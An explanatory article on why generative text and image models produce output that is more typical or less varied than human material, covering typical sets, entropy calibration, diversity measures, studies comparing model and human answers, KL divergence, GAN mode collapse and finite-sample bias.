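# Overly typical output from generative models, and whether it fades as they improve

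## What it means for output to be too typical

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large number of existing examples. Familiar examples are ChatGPT for text and Midjourney for images. People who use such models a lot tend to notice that the output repeats itself, with the same tree, the same metaphor, or the same smooth portrait with slightly too much colour. "Hyper-typicality" is a convenient label for this, though not an established term. It covers output that is closer to the prototype of its kind, or varies less, than the real or human-made material the model imitates.

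Most real trees are ordinary, so a model that mostly draws ordinary trees is working correctly. Its output is too typical only if the trees it draws are more ordinary than real ones. Defining that excess takes a little probability theory.

### Models as probability distributions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, so the model defines a probability distribution over every string it could write. Image generators define a distribution over pictures, usually by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The distribution depends on the prompt, which is the user's request, so "a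 tree" and "a dead tree in fog" make different pictures likely.

Temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and at zero the program always takes the top token. Entropy measures how unpredictable the draws are, usually in bits. It is the average negative logarithm of their probability. Perplexity applies the same idea to a particular text and is lower when the text is more predictable. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing evenly among 20 tokens at each step.

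Developers first train a network only to predict data. This stage, the longest, produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the second model. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as code that passes its tests.

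### The likeliest output and the usual output

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, which is about eleven million times the probability of any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet someone who tosses the coin 100 times will almost certainly never see all heads. Only one sequence is all heads, but roughly 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60, so together they are far more likely. About 97% of sets of 100 tosses have between 50 and 70 heads.

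All heads is the mode of this distribution, its most probable output. The sequences that actually turn up belong to the typical set. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, use the same coin and give the standard definition. A sequence x of N tosses is typical if

2^(−N(H + ε)) ≤ p(x) ≤ 2^(−N(H − ε))

where H is the entropy per toss and ε is a small tolerance. In words, a typical sequence carries close to the average amount of information, information being the negative logarithm of probability. For this coin H is 0.97 bits. A sequence with 60 heads carries 97 bits in all, and the all-heads sequence only 74. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits per toss, every sequence with 43 to 77 heads is in the set and all heads is well outside it. However small the tolerance, the typical set ends up with nearly all the probability once N is large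 enough.

The effect appears even in short sequences. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses the example of 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. All 20 tosses come up heads about 0.08% of the time, while 13, 14 or 15 come up heads over 53% of the time.

Text behaves much like the coin. The most probable output of a translation model is often the empty string, and searching for high-probability stories produces dull, generic prose. Meister and colleagues had one model write stories and another summarise news articles, using several methods of choosing tokens, and paid people to rate the results alongside human originals. The highly rated texts carried an amount of information close to the model's entropy, while the badly rated ones tended to carry much less. The experiment barely tested texts that carry too much information,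 since under 5% of the rated texts were above the band around the entropy. The typical set is only an analogy here, because language models do not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Sampling and maximising

A 2022 dispute about face generators concerned this difference between drawing from a distribution and searching for an extreme. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's older worry that a powerful AI whose values matched ours except for one missing component would build a terrible future. Katja Grace wrote that one could just as well call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image models trained on faces do not leave out the nose. Almost none of the portraits on a well-known site of generated faces looked deformed. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that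 she should wake him when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image" looks human. On this view, a goal-seeking system searches for whatever scores highest, and the picture that scores highest on a network's learned measure of "face" may look nothing like a person.

Grace's defenders answered that face generators sample rather than maximise, and that even the face at the very centre of one generator's input distribution is a normal human face. Soares's defenders agreed about generators but said this did not help, because the systems they fear are planners, which do maximise. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a later essay, grants Grace that "leaving one thing out" now looks less likely. It shifts the question to whether a learned judgement stays reliable when a strong search pushes it toward inputs unlike its training data, and finds some hopeful evidence in experiments on image classifiers. Grace's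 side better describes how generators produce pictures. Commercial models do not purely sample, though, since preference training partly maximises what raters like, and guidance, a sampling method for image models, exaggerates the features that mark a picture as fitting its prompt.

### A sampler with no excess

A model that matched its source exactly would give every possible output the same probability as the source does, so it would draw stunted and lopsided trees as often as they appear in the source. Nearly all its output would be typical in the technical sense, but none would be too typical, because no test could distinguish its samples from the source's, however many were drawn. Any measured excess of typicality therefore comes from the data, the training or the sampling.

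Nobody can check whether a model's distribution matches that of human text over all possible strings, but a weaker condition can be measured. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model calibrated if the entropy of its output equals its log loss on human text, which is the average information that human text carries when scored by the model. Output with too little entropy tends to be repetitive, and output with too much tends to be incoherent. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still be wrong. For example, a model that treated the 60% coin as fair would pass, because the entropy of its own tosses and its log loss on the real ones are both one bit per toss.

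When Cao and colleagues applied the test to base models with up to about 70 billion parameters, on encyclopedia passages, stories and code, the output usually had too much entropy, and the gap grew as the text went on. This is likely because each token the model draws becomes input for the next, so an odd choice can derail what follows. Ahmed and Singh restate a related mathematical result, that even a model with a very small error per token can, in the worst case, end up far from the entropy of its source over a long passage. Lower temperature and post-training both reduced entropy, and post-training took some of the largest models below the calibrated level. Plain sampling from a base model tends to produce text that is too erratic, which counts against the idea that learning to predict text must, by itself, produce bland text.

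Whether a model's output matches its source also depends on which source is used for the comparison. People post flattering photographs and delete the others, so a model that sampled perfectly from photographs on the web would still produce more flattering faces than a census of faces would, because of how the data was collected.

### Four effects under one name

Complaints about typical output conflate at least four ways a model can depart from a calibrated sampler. These are easier to distinguish in a concrete case, such as a thousand generated pictures of trees compared with a thousand photographs of trees.

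The generated trees may cluster around a prototype, a straight trunk under a round crown, so that they are on average closer to the centre of the category than the trees in the photographs. The equivalent for faces is looking average. Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average* says that a face with perfect symmetry and mathematically average features is more likely to be artificial, because real faces almost always have minor asymmetries. This is a rule of thumb with no stated error rate.

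Low variance means that a model's outputs resemble one another. They often resemble a prototype too, but they don't have to. A model that answered every request for a tree with the same lightning-scarred pine would be extremely repetitive, even though that pine is not a typical tree. The relevant measurement is the similarity between pairs of outputs.

When a model exaggerates an attribute, its outputs as a whole shift past the real average. For example, leaves are greener than real leaves, and colours are more saturated than a camera would record. "Typical" is slightly misleading here, because the outputs overshoot the typical value and may still vary as much as real examples do.

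Attractiveness is a well-measured example. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators plain prompts that combined an ethnic or national category, a sex and an occupation, without mentioning looks. They used two neural networks trained on human attractiveness ratings to score 51,300 of the resulting faces and 89,435 photographs of real people. Faces from 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly higher than the photographs on both scales. Because the automated scores agree only moderately with human judgement, the researchers also asked 550 American adults to rate a subset of the images. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the adults rated the generated faces as more attractive than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

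The size of such an excess depends on the baseline. When Alvero and colleagues compared the same faces with 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models, the fashion models scored higher on average, although 23% of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model. A generator's faces can therefore be far too attractive to represent the public and still be less attractive, on average, than those of fashion models.

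Missing rare cases are the hardest of the four to notice. Some real trees are dead, bent flat by wind, or growing out of a wall. A model can omit all of these and hardly change the average tree or the spread around it, because rare cases contribute little to either. Detecting the loss requires counting how many of the real kinds appear in the output.

The distinctions matter in practice. For instance, raising a language model's temperature adds variety but won't necessarily correct a shifted average, and it may produce nonsense before it restores any particular rare case.

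### One output and a thousand

Any of these effects can be large without being visible in a single output. Observers can no longer tell generated portraits from photographs, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). In one experiment it covers, people judged White AI faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces, and those who made the most errors were the most confident. This result is consistent with generated faces being concentrated around a prototype, but does not prove that they are. A real person could have an unusually average face, so one such face is not enough to show that the next hundred will be unusually average too.

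Lowering the coin's temperature to 0.8 raises the chance of heads from 60% to about 62.4%. A run of 100 tosses with 62 heads is unremarkable for either the original or the cooled coin, so nobody could tell from that run which coin produced it. Over a thousand runs of 100 tosses, however, the cooled coin averages about 62.4 heads per run and the original about 60, a gap some fifteen times the statistical error of the average.

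Rare cases need even larger samples. If one real tree in a thousand grows out of a wall, a perfect sampler has a 37% chance of producing none in its first thousand pictures of trees, so their absence is only weak evidence that the sampler is too typical. The chance of producing none in five thousand pictures is below 1%.

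## Measuring how concentrated language model output is compared with people's

To find out whether a model's answers vary less than people's, researchers need many answers from each and a measure of how spread out the answers are. They use several such measures, which can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

### Measures that count answers

Suppose a hundred requests to name a tree bring 95 answers of "oak", three of "maple" and two of "pine". Three different trees came up, but a plain count of three hides the fact that nearly every answer was the same. The effective number of answers takes the shares into account. It is the exponential of the entropy:

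N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the i-th answer and ln is the natural logarithm. For the trees, the three terms are 0.95 × 0.051 = 0.049, 0.03 × 3.507 = 0.105 and 0.02 × 3.912 = 0.078. They add up to 0.232, so the effective number is e^0.232, or about 1.26. The hundred answers are about as varied as a set with 1.26 equally common trees. If oak, maple and pine had been equally common, the effective number would have been three.

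An alternative starts from the collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. It equals the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.904 for the trees, and dividing one by it gives an effective number of 1.11. This version gives rare answers less weight. Ecologists use both formulas to count species and call the family they belong to Hill numbers.

Surprisal scores a single answer instead of a set. It is the information that an answer carries, −log₂ p, so in the example "oak" scores 0.07 bits and "pine" 5.6. Surprisal is useful for comparing one model with others. A model that always answered "pine" would have an effective number of one, the lowest possible, but a high surprisal when measured against the other models' answers.

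### Measures that use similarity

Two stories or two pieces of advice almost never match word for word, so longer texts need a measure of similarity. Most studies use embeddings. A separate neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is then their similarity. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The simplest summary is the mean over all pairs of n texts:

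S = (2 / n(n−1)) × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that such an average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. Imagine answers that fall into equally common groups, with a similarity of 1 inside a group and 0 between groups. In a large sample the average dissimilarity is 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four, 0.875 with eight and 0.94 with sixteen, so the later doublings hardly register. Their own measure doubles each time. It puts all the similarities into an n × n table K, divides the table by n, and takes its eigenvalues λᵢ. These are never negative and add up to one, so they can play the part of the shares in the entropy formula:

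VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If different trees count as completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the Vendi score is again 1.26. Partial similarity between answers lowers the score. For example, two equally common answers with a similarity of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, which gives a score of 1.53 instead of 2. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the construction to the other Hill numbers.

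The choice of measure matters because "diversity" covers several properties. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The tree example has a variety of three and very poor balance. Its effective number would not change if "pine" became "palm", because the formula doesn't account for disparity. Su and colleagues built series of datasets in which only one of the three properties changed, and checked whether each of 21 embedding-based measures moved in the right direction. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties.

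### Asking 105 models to name a tree

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking models for a single word. It used 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and sent each prompt eight times to 105 models from more than twenty developers, at a requested temperature of 1. A script merged plurals and spelling variants, then counted two answers as the same only if the words matched. Some models became unavailable before the study grew to its full size, but 78,348 usable answers remained.

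"Oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. At the low end, honesty, the most common virtue, made up only 23%. One prompt asked for a word without naming a category, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The next most common, "apple", made up about 5%.

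When models didn't give the most common answer, they usually gave the second most common one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison.

Each model's score is the average surprisal of its answers, judged by what all the other models said:

s(a) = −log₂ [(count(a) + 1) / (n + V)]

Here count(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, n is the number of answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of distinct answers. Adding one to the count keeps an answer that no other model gave from having infinite surprisal. Scores ran from 1.00 bits for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. The next highest score was 3.68. Invalid answers can also raise a score. In a hand-checked sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid, and most of the rest did not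 belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

Models also reach high scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, so its answers were repetitive but unusual. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, varied its answers between runs. When Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, WizardLM-2's score fell by 2.1 bits and it became the most conventional model of all. This check was far from complete, because 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature setting, including those for every Claude model. Among 25 models that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 1.54 bits with the services' default settings and 2.10 with reasoning switched off, so some of the conformity comes from how companies run their models.

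Asking for one word could itself have caused the agreement, but without that request, "oak" still came first in 95% of the replies. The exceptions were categories whose answers are people's names. Asked to name a painter in one word, most models chose Picasso, but in free replies the most common choice was Vincent van Gogh, whose name is harder to fit into one word.

Word frequency only partly explains which answers the models favor. Parikh compared the answers with a word-frequency list drawn from several large collections of text. Within a category, the models tended to give more common words more often (the average rank correlation was 0.30), but the top answer was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato", for example, is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for four of 828 vegetables. A program that chose among the models' answers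 in proportion to their frequency in text would give the top answer 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time.

This rules out raw word frequency, but not a subtler version of the idea. A word can be rare in text as a whole and still be the usual reply to a certain question, and a model trained to predict text would learn that. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked, but it is easy to imagine people offering it when asked for a word.

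### What people answer

For a human baseline, Parikh used category norms, which psychologists collect by asking people to list members of a category. The norms came from a 2004 study of American undergraduates by Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky, and 20 of their categories matched the census. Parikh treated the first item on each person's list as their answer.

The models were more concentrated than the students in 18 of the 20 categories. On average the top answer took 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. The students had 4.8 answers per category with a share above 5%, and the models had 2.8. Some of the students' second choices almost disappeared:

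| Category | Answer | Share of model answers | Share of students' first responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

These figures pool eight answers per model but use one per student. A student asked to name a tree eight times might well have said "oak" every time, so a fairer comparison gives each model a single vote for its most frequent answer. Parikh did this for the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students', and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The main difference, then, is that students disagree with one another much more than models do. Some student had also given the answers that received 92% of the models' votes.

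The baseline has weaknesses. The students wrote lists while the models gave single words, and the categories in the norms tend to have strong prototypes. Wording can also change the result. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt used the norms' phrase, "a precious stone". For six categories where the wording differed, Parikh therefore used a rerun with the exact phrase on 44 of the models.

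Undergraduates in one country around 2004 are also a narrow group. People of other ages and countries would probably add variety, so sampling only these students more likely understates the gap than exaggerates it. Only a very unusual set of students could explain a difference between 2.2 and 8.9. The result covers only short answers in English, though, and doesn't directly show whether models' stories or arguments are more alike than people's.

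### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study of longer answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's computer science school, where the lead author was a doctoral student (Allen School, 2026). The team collected 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as for ideas or creative writing, and had many models answer a selection of them 50 times each. They reported that in 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Different models also resembled one another, and the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models on average.

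The paper's leading example was a request for a metaphor about time. In the original version of the paper, the answers of 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on 15 newer models and on answers from 43 of the original study's models, which the first team shared. The two-cluster picture came from reducing the embeddings to two dimensions. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and clustering methods that used more dimensions almost always found more than two groups. The researchers also had a language model label what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. In the original study's answers, 90.2% mentioned a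 river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving.

The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers were, if anything, more concentrated than it suggested. The new models showed the same pattern. A river appeared in 80.5% of their answers, and many other comparisons appeared less often. Much of that variety came from a few models that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that offered only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics in the reanalysis.

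### Why the threshold proves little

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null, which is the similarity to expect if the models were not repeating themselves. For this, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests. Their similarity is typically about 0.11, and only about one pair in two thousand reaches 0.8. However, any two sensible answers to the same request, including two written by people, share a subject, much of their vocabulary and often a format. They would easily be more similar than a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen.

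As a stricter null, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs by a language model's labels and, separately, by clustering the embeddings. With either method, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. The share of pairs above 0.8 was 20% with the labels and 32% with the clusters. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the share under the stricter null, so an effect remains, but it is far smaller than the original comparison implied.

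These figures allow a rough estimate of how often two answers shared an idea. If every pair with a shared idea passed the threshold, along with 20% to 32% of the other pairs, then 43% to 52% of all pairs would have to share an idea for 61% to pass overall. If some pairs with a shared idea fell below the threshold, that share would have to be higher. The estimate assumes that the rates are the same in both sets of answers, but it suggests that the similarity scores reflect a good deal of real repetition.

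Neither team had a human baseline, so it is unknown whether people would repeat one another less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but dropped it when they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The missing baseline matters particularly for the time example, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity and a crowd of human writers might also favour that metaphor. The stricter null, by contrast, could make the remaining effect look too small. It consists of model answers, so if models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, the null is too high.

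The count of eight models in the top 50 has the same problem. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if each model wrote in its own distinct way, and from about 22 of the 25 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has worked out what count 25 independent writers would produce.

Exact matching avoids part of this dispute. Two one-word answers either match or don't, so there is no threshold to choose, and neither length nor style can make different answers look alike. In Parikh's trial with free-form answers, an embedding measure rated Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 the most unusual model because it was wordy and formatted its answers differently. With one-word answers, it was more conventional than most. But exact matching needs a human baseline as much as embeddings do, because some questions have an obvious answer that almost everyone will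 give. The census has such a baseline for 20 of its 96 categories, which makes it the stronger of the two pieces of evidence that models are more alike than people.

### Asking for something different

The original version of *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that reducing the similarity required changes in training, because the sampling method min-p had left most of it in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's own human evaluations never showed that it increases variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods. They instead tested five rewordings of the prompt across 12 topics and 15 models. All five generally raised the variety of the embeddings. In the most effective one, the model was told that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score, from 44 to 120 for all models together.

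The evidence of new *ideas* is weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be labelled. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Some of the extra variety may therefore be in wording rather than content. Nobody checked the quality of the answers.

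Parikh found a similar limit with fruit. Forty-four models gave four different answers when asked for a fruit and twelve when asked for an *unusual* fruit, but 44% of the answers to the second request were durian and 34% were rambutan. Users can quite easily get models to avoid the standard answer, but the models then tend to choose the same alternatives.

### When models vary more than people

Models sometimes give more varied answers than the people they are compared with, which is called over-dispersion. In the category norms, two thirds of the American students named their own country, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada. Similarly, text sampled from base models usually had too much entropy, as the first section described.

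Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, looked for departures in both directions. They divided the model's collision probability by that of the people it should represent:

R = C(model) / C(people)

A ratio of 1 means the model has as many effective choices as people do. At 2 it has half as many, and below 1 it has more. The study covered four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, each with two to four billion parameters.

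One test used three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a survey question, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the answers members of that group had given. Three of the models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92, where 1 is the human level. The smaller Qwen model was close to that level, at 0.99 to 1.10.

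The other test used programming problems with many human solutions. Two programs that do the same thing rarely match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues converted each program into a tree that represents its structure and measured similarity by how many changes would turn one tree into the other. They used the average similarity of pairs in place of the collision probability. Both Gemma models were again less varied than people, but both Qwen models were more varied, including the larger one, which had been less varied than people on surveys. The ratios for the four models ran from 0.74 to 1.64.

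The code comparison may overstate the models' variety, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. There are many more ways to write a wrong program than a right one. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat narrow output as a fixed property of language models, since whether the output was too narrow or too varied depended on both the model and the task.

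Further training on human answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they had started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could make a ratio worse. On one American survey, the smaller Qwen model's ratio started at almost exactly 1 and rose to 2.22 before falling back toward 1.

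As with calibrated entropy, a model can have a ratio of 1 and still favour the wrong answers. Skobelev and colleagues checked for this by calculating how much probability would have to move between options to match the human answers. Before the extra training, the median amount was at least 32% for every model on every survey, including the Qwen model whose answers were about as varied as people's. After training on all the data, it was between 6% and 11%.

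## How training objectives, finite data and decoding reduce variety

Training moves a model's distribution toward that of its data. The two rarely match exactly, and which differences remain depends on how the training procedure measures the mismatch.

### Two directions of divergence

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions. With p for the data and q for the model:

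forward: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

The forward and reverse divergences are both zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. The forward divergence averages over real examples, so it becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the data. The reverse divergence averages over the model's output, so it becomes very large if the model produces things that never occur in the data, but it barely penalises the model for leaving out real examples.

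*Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) illustrates this with a target that has two narrow peaks, at −3 and +3, each with a variance of 0.01 and half of the probability. The model is a single bell curve with an adjustable centre and width, so it can't reproduce both peaks. The lowest forward divergence comes from a very wide curve centred on 0, with a variance of 9.01, which is the variance of the whole target. The lowest reverse divergence comes from a narrow curve that sits on one peak and ignores the other. Each solution scores terribly by the other measure:

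| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve over both peaks | 3.9 bits | 258 bits |
| Narrow curve on one peak | about 1,300 bits | 1 bit |

Both curves model the data poorly. Fewer than 10% of the wide curve's samples land within 0.3 of a peak, compared with 99.7% of the real data, and its most likely value, 0, practically never occurs in the data. The narrow curve produces only realistic values but misses half of the data. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows that, for this kind of target, the midpoint that is best for the forward divergence is typically not even a local optimum for the reverse divergence.

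### Why likelihood training leans toward coverage

A base model learns by maximising the probability of its training text, which is the same as minimising its average log loss. That loss equals the entropy of the data, which training can't change, plus the forward divergence between the data and the model, so training minimises the divergence. If a sentence continues in a certain way 1% of the time, that continuation adds 0.07 bits to the average loss when the model gives it the correct probability, and 0.30 bits when the model gives it a probability of one in a billion. Likelihood training therefore discourages a model from dropping rare cases.

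Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove a more exact result. Once training has reached a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss, the following holds on average over the training data:

H(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The model's entropy exceeds the entropy of the data by exactly the remaining divergence between the two. A model that can't fit its data is therefore too uncertain rather than too confident. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this relationship in language models after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning.

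The right-hand side is also the model's log loss, so the result means the model is calibrated, in Cao and colleagues' sense, as long as its input is real text. The excess entropy they measured appeared when models continued their own output.

Reverse divergence is common in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), recent methods tend to use it because it gives better benchmark results, but students often become more confident than their teachers and produce less varied output. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the tokens where the teacher is most uncertain, and adds forward divergence at those tokens to counter it. In image generators that work in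 a single step, *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) also links divergences that favour a few peaks to a lack of diversity. Preference training also uses reverse divergence, as the next section explains.

The direction matters less if the student can match the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman show that the two divergences have nearly the same effect when the student starts close to its teacher and has enough capacity to copy it. Reverse divergence can even raise entropy. It can be rewritten as

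KL(q‖p) = −Σ q(x) log₂ p(x) − H(q)

The first term draws the student toward the teacher's most probable tokens, and the second rewards entropy. If the teacher spreads its probability widely, the first term is nearly the same for every token and the second dominates. This happened in a simplified simulation but not, on average, in the language models that Zucchet and Linderman trained.

### Mode collapse in adversarial networks

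The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of image generator with two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training improves the discriminator's estimates while pushing the generator toward images that the discriminator rates as real. In theory, training can settle at a point where the generated images follow the data distribution exactly and the discriminator always estimates a probability of one half.

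Collapse can begin when the discriminator rates one picture above all others, for example by giving a picture of a brown dog a 90% chance of being real and every other picture less. The generator's score for an image depends only on the discriminator's estimate for that image, so the hundredth copy of the dog scores as high as the first. The generator can therefore raise its average score by turning more of its random inputs into the dog. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) includes a proof that, against a fixed discriminator, the best generator turns every input into an image with the highest rating. As copies of the dog accumulate among the fakes, the discriminator lowers its estimate for that picture until another has the highest rating, and the generator moves on to that one.

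Ian Goodfellow, who introduced GANs with colleagues in 2014, reproduces an experiment in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) in which the generator should have learned several clusters of points but produced one cluster at a time and kept switching between them. He adds that complete collapse was rare in practice but partial collapse was common, where the generator produced, for instance, many images with the same colours or several views of one dog.

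Goodfellow attributed this collapse to the training procedure rather than to the choice of divergence, which many researchers had assumed was the cause. He gave two reasons to doubt that assumption. GANs that minimised the forward divergence also collapsed, and GANs often covered fewer peaks of the data distribution than they had the capacity for, whereas the reverse divergence favours covering as many as the model can fit. The generator should be optimised against the discriminator's best response, but when both networks are trained at once, it is often optimised as if the discriminator were fixed. One successful remedy let the discriminator compare each image with others from the same batch, so it could detect generated images by their similarity to one another.

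This problem is mostly in the past because diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training images, have replaced GANs as the standard approach. Diffusion models are more stable to train, and in their basic form they are trained without a discriminator.

### Real images are still more varied

The image models that replaced GANs still produce less variety than real image collections contain. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) compared real images with the output of well-known research models, including GANs and diffusion models, using the Vendi score (the effective number of different items, described in the previous section). On ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of objects), FFHQ (faces) and MS-COCO (everyday scenes), the generated images scored below the real ones at every sample size tested, up to 20,000. The table gives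 scores for two of these collections and for a fourth, of bedrooms.

| Images | Real | Most varied generator | Least varied generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 | 2,280 | 1,655 |
| FFHQ | 513 | 344 | 153 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 275 | 239 | 197 |

Generated images fall short of real ones in variety by 10% to 70%. The most varied generators for ImageNet and for bedrooms were both diffusion models. Real images scored at least as high as generated ones with all four embedding networks tested, so the result does not depend on one way of comparing images.

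Farnia and colleagues suggest that part of the shortfall exists before training begins, because a finite sample tends to look less varied than its source. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. An estimate from two tosses is zero bits if they match and one bit if they differ. Both cases are equally likely, so the average estimate is half a bit. For some distributions, a single sample can give an estimate that is too high, but the average estimate never exceeds the true entropy. With r possible outcomes and a large number n of draws, the average shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n), measured with natural logarithms. For a thousand kinds of tree and ten thousand draws, this is 0.05, which makes the effective number of kinds about 5% too low.

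The bias is much larger when the number of kinds is close to the number of draws. If 16,384 kinds are equally common, 20,000 draws give an effective number of kinds of only about 10,200. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score also never falls as the sample grows. For the real image collections, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, the largest sample for which they could compute it exactly. A training set is a sample too, so a model that matched it perfectly would lack the same variety that the training set lacks.

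To test whether this matters, they trained the same generators on less data. StyleGAN-XL, a late and powerful GAN, scored about 2,200 when trained on all of ImageNet, 1,432 on half of it and 255 on a tenth. A diffusion model for faces scored 295 when trained on its full dataset and 170 on a quarter of it.

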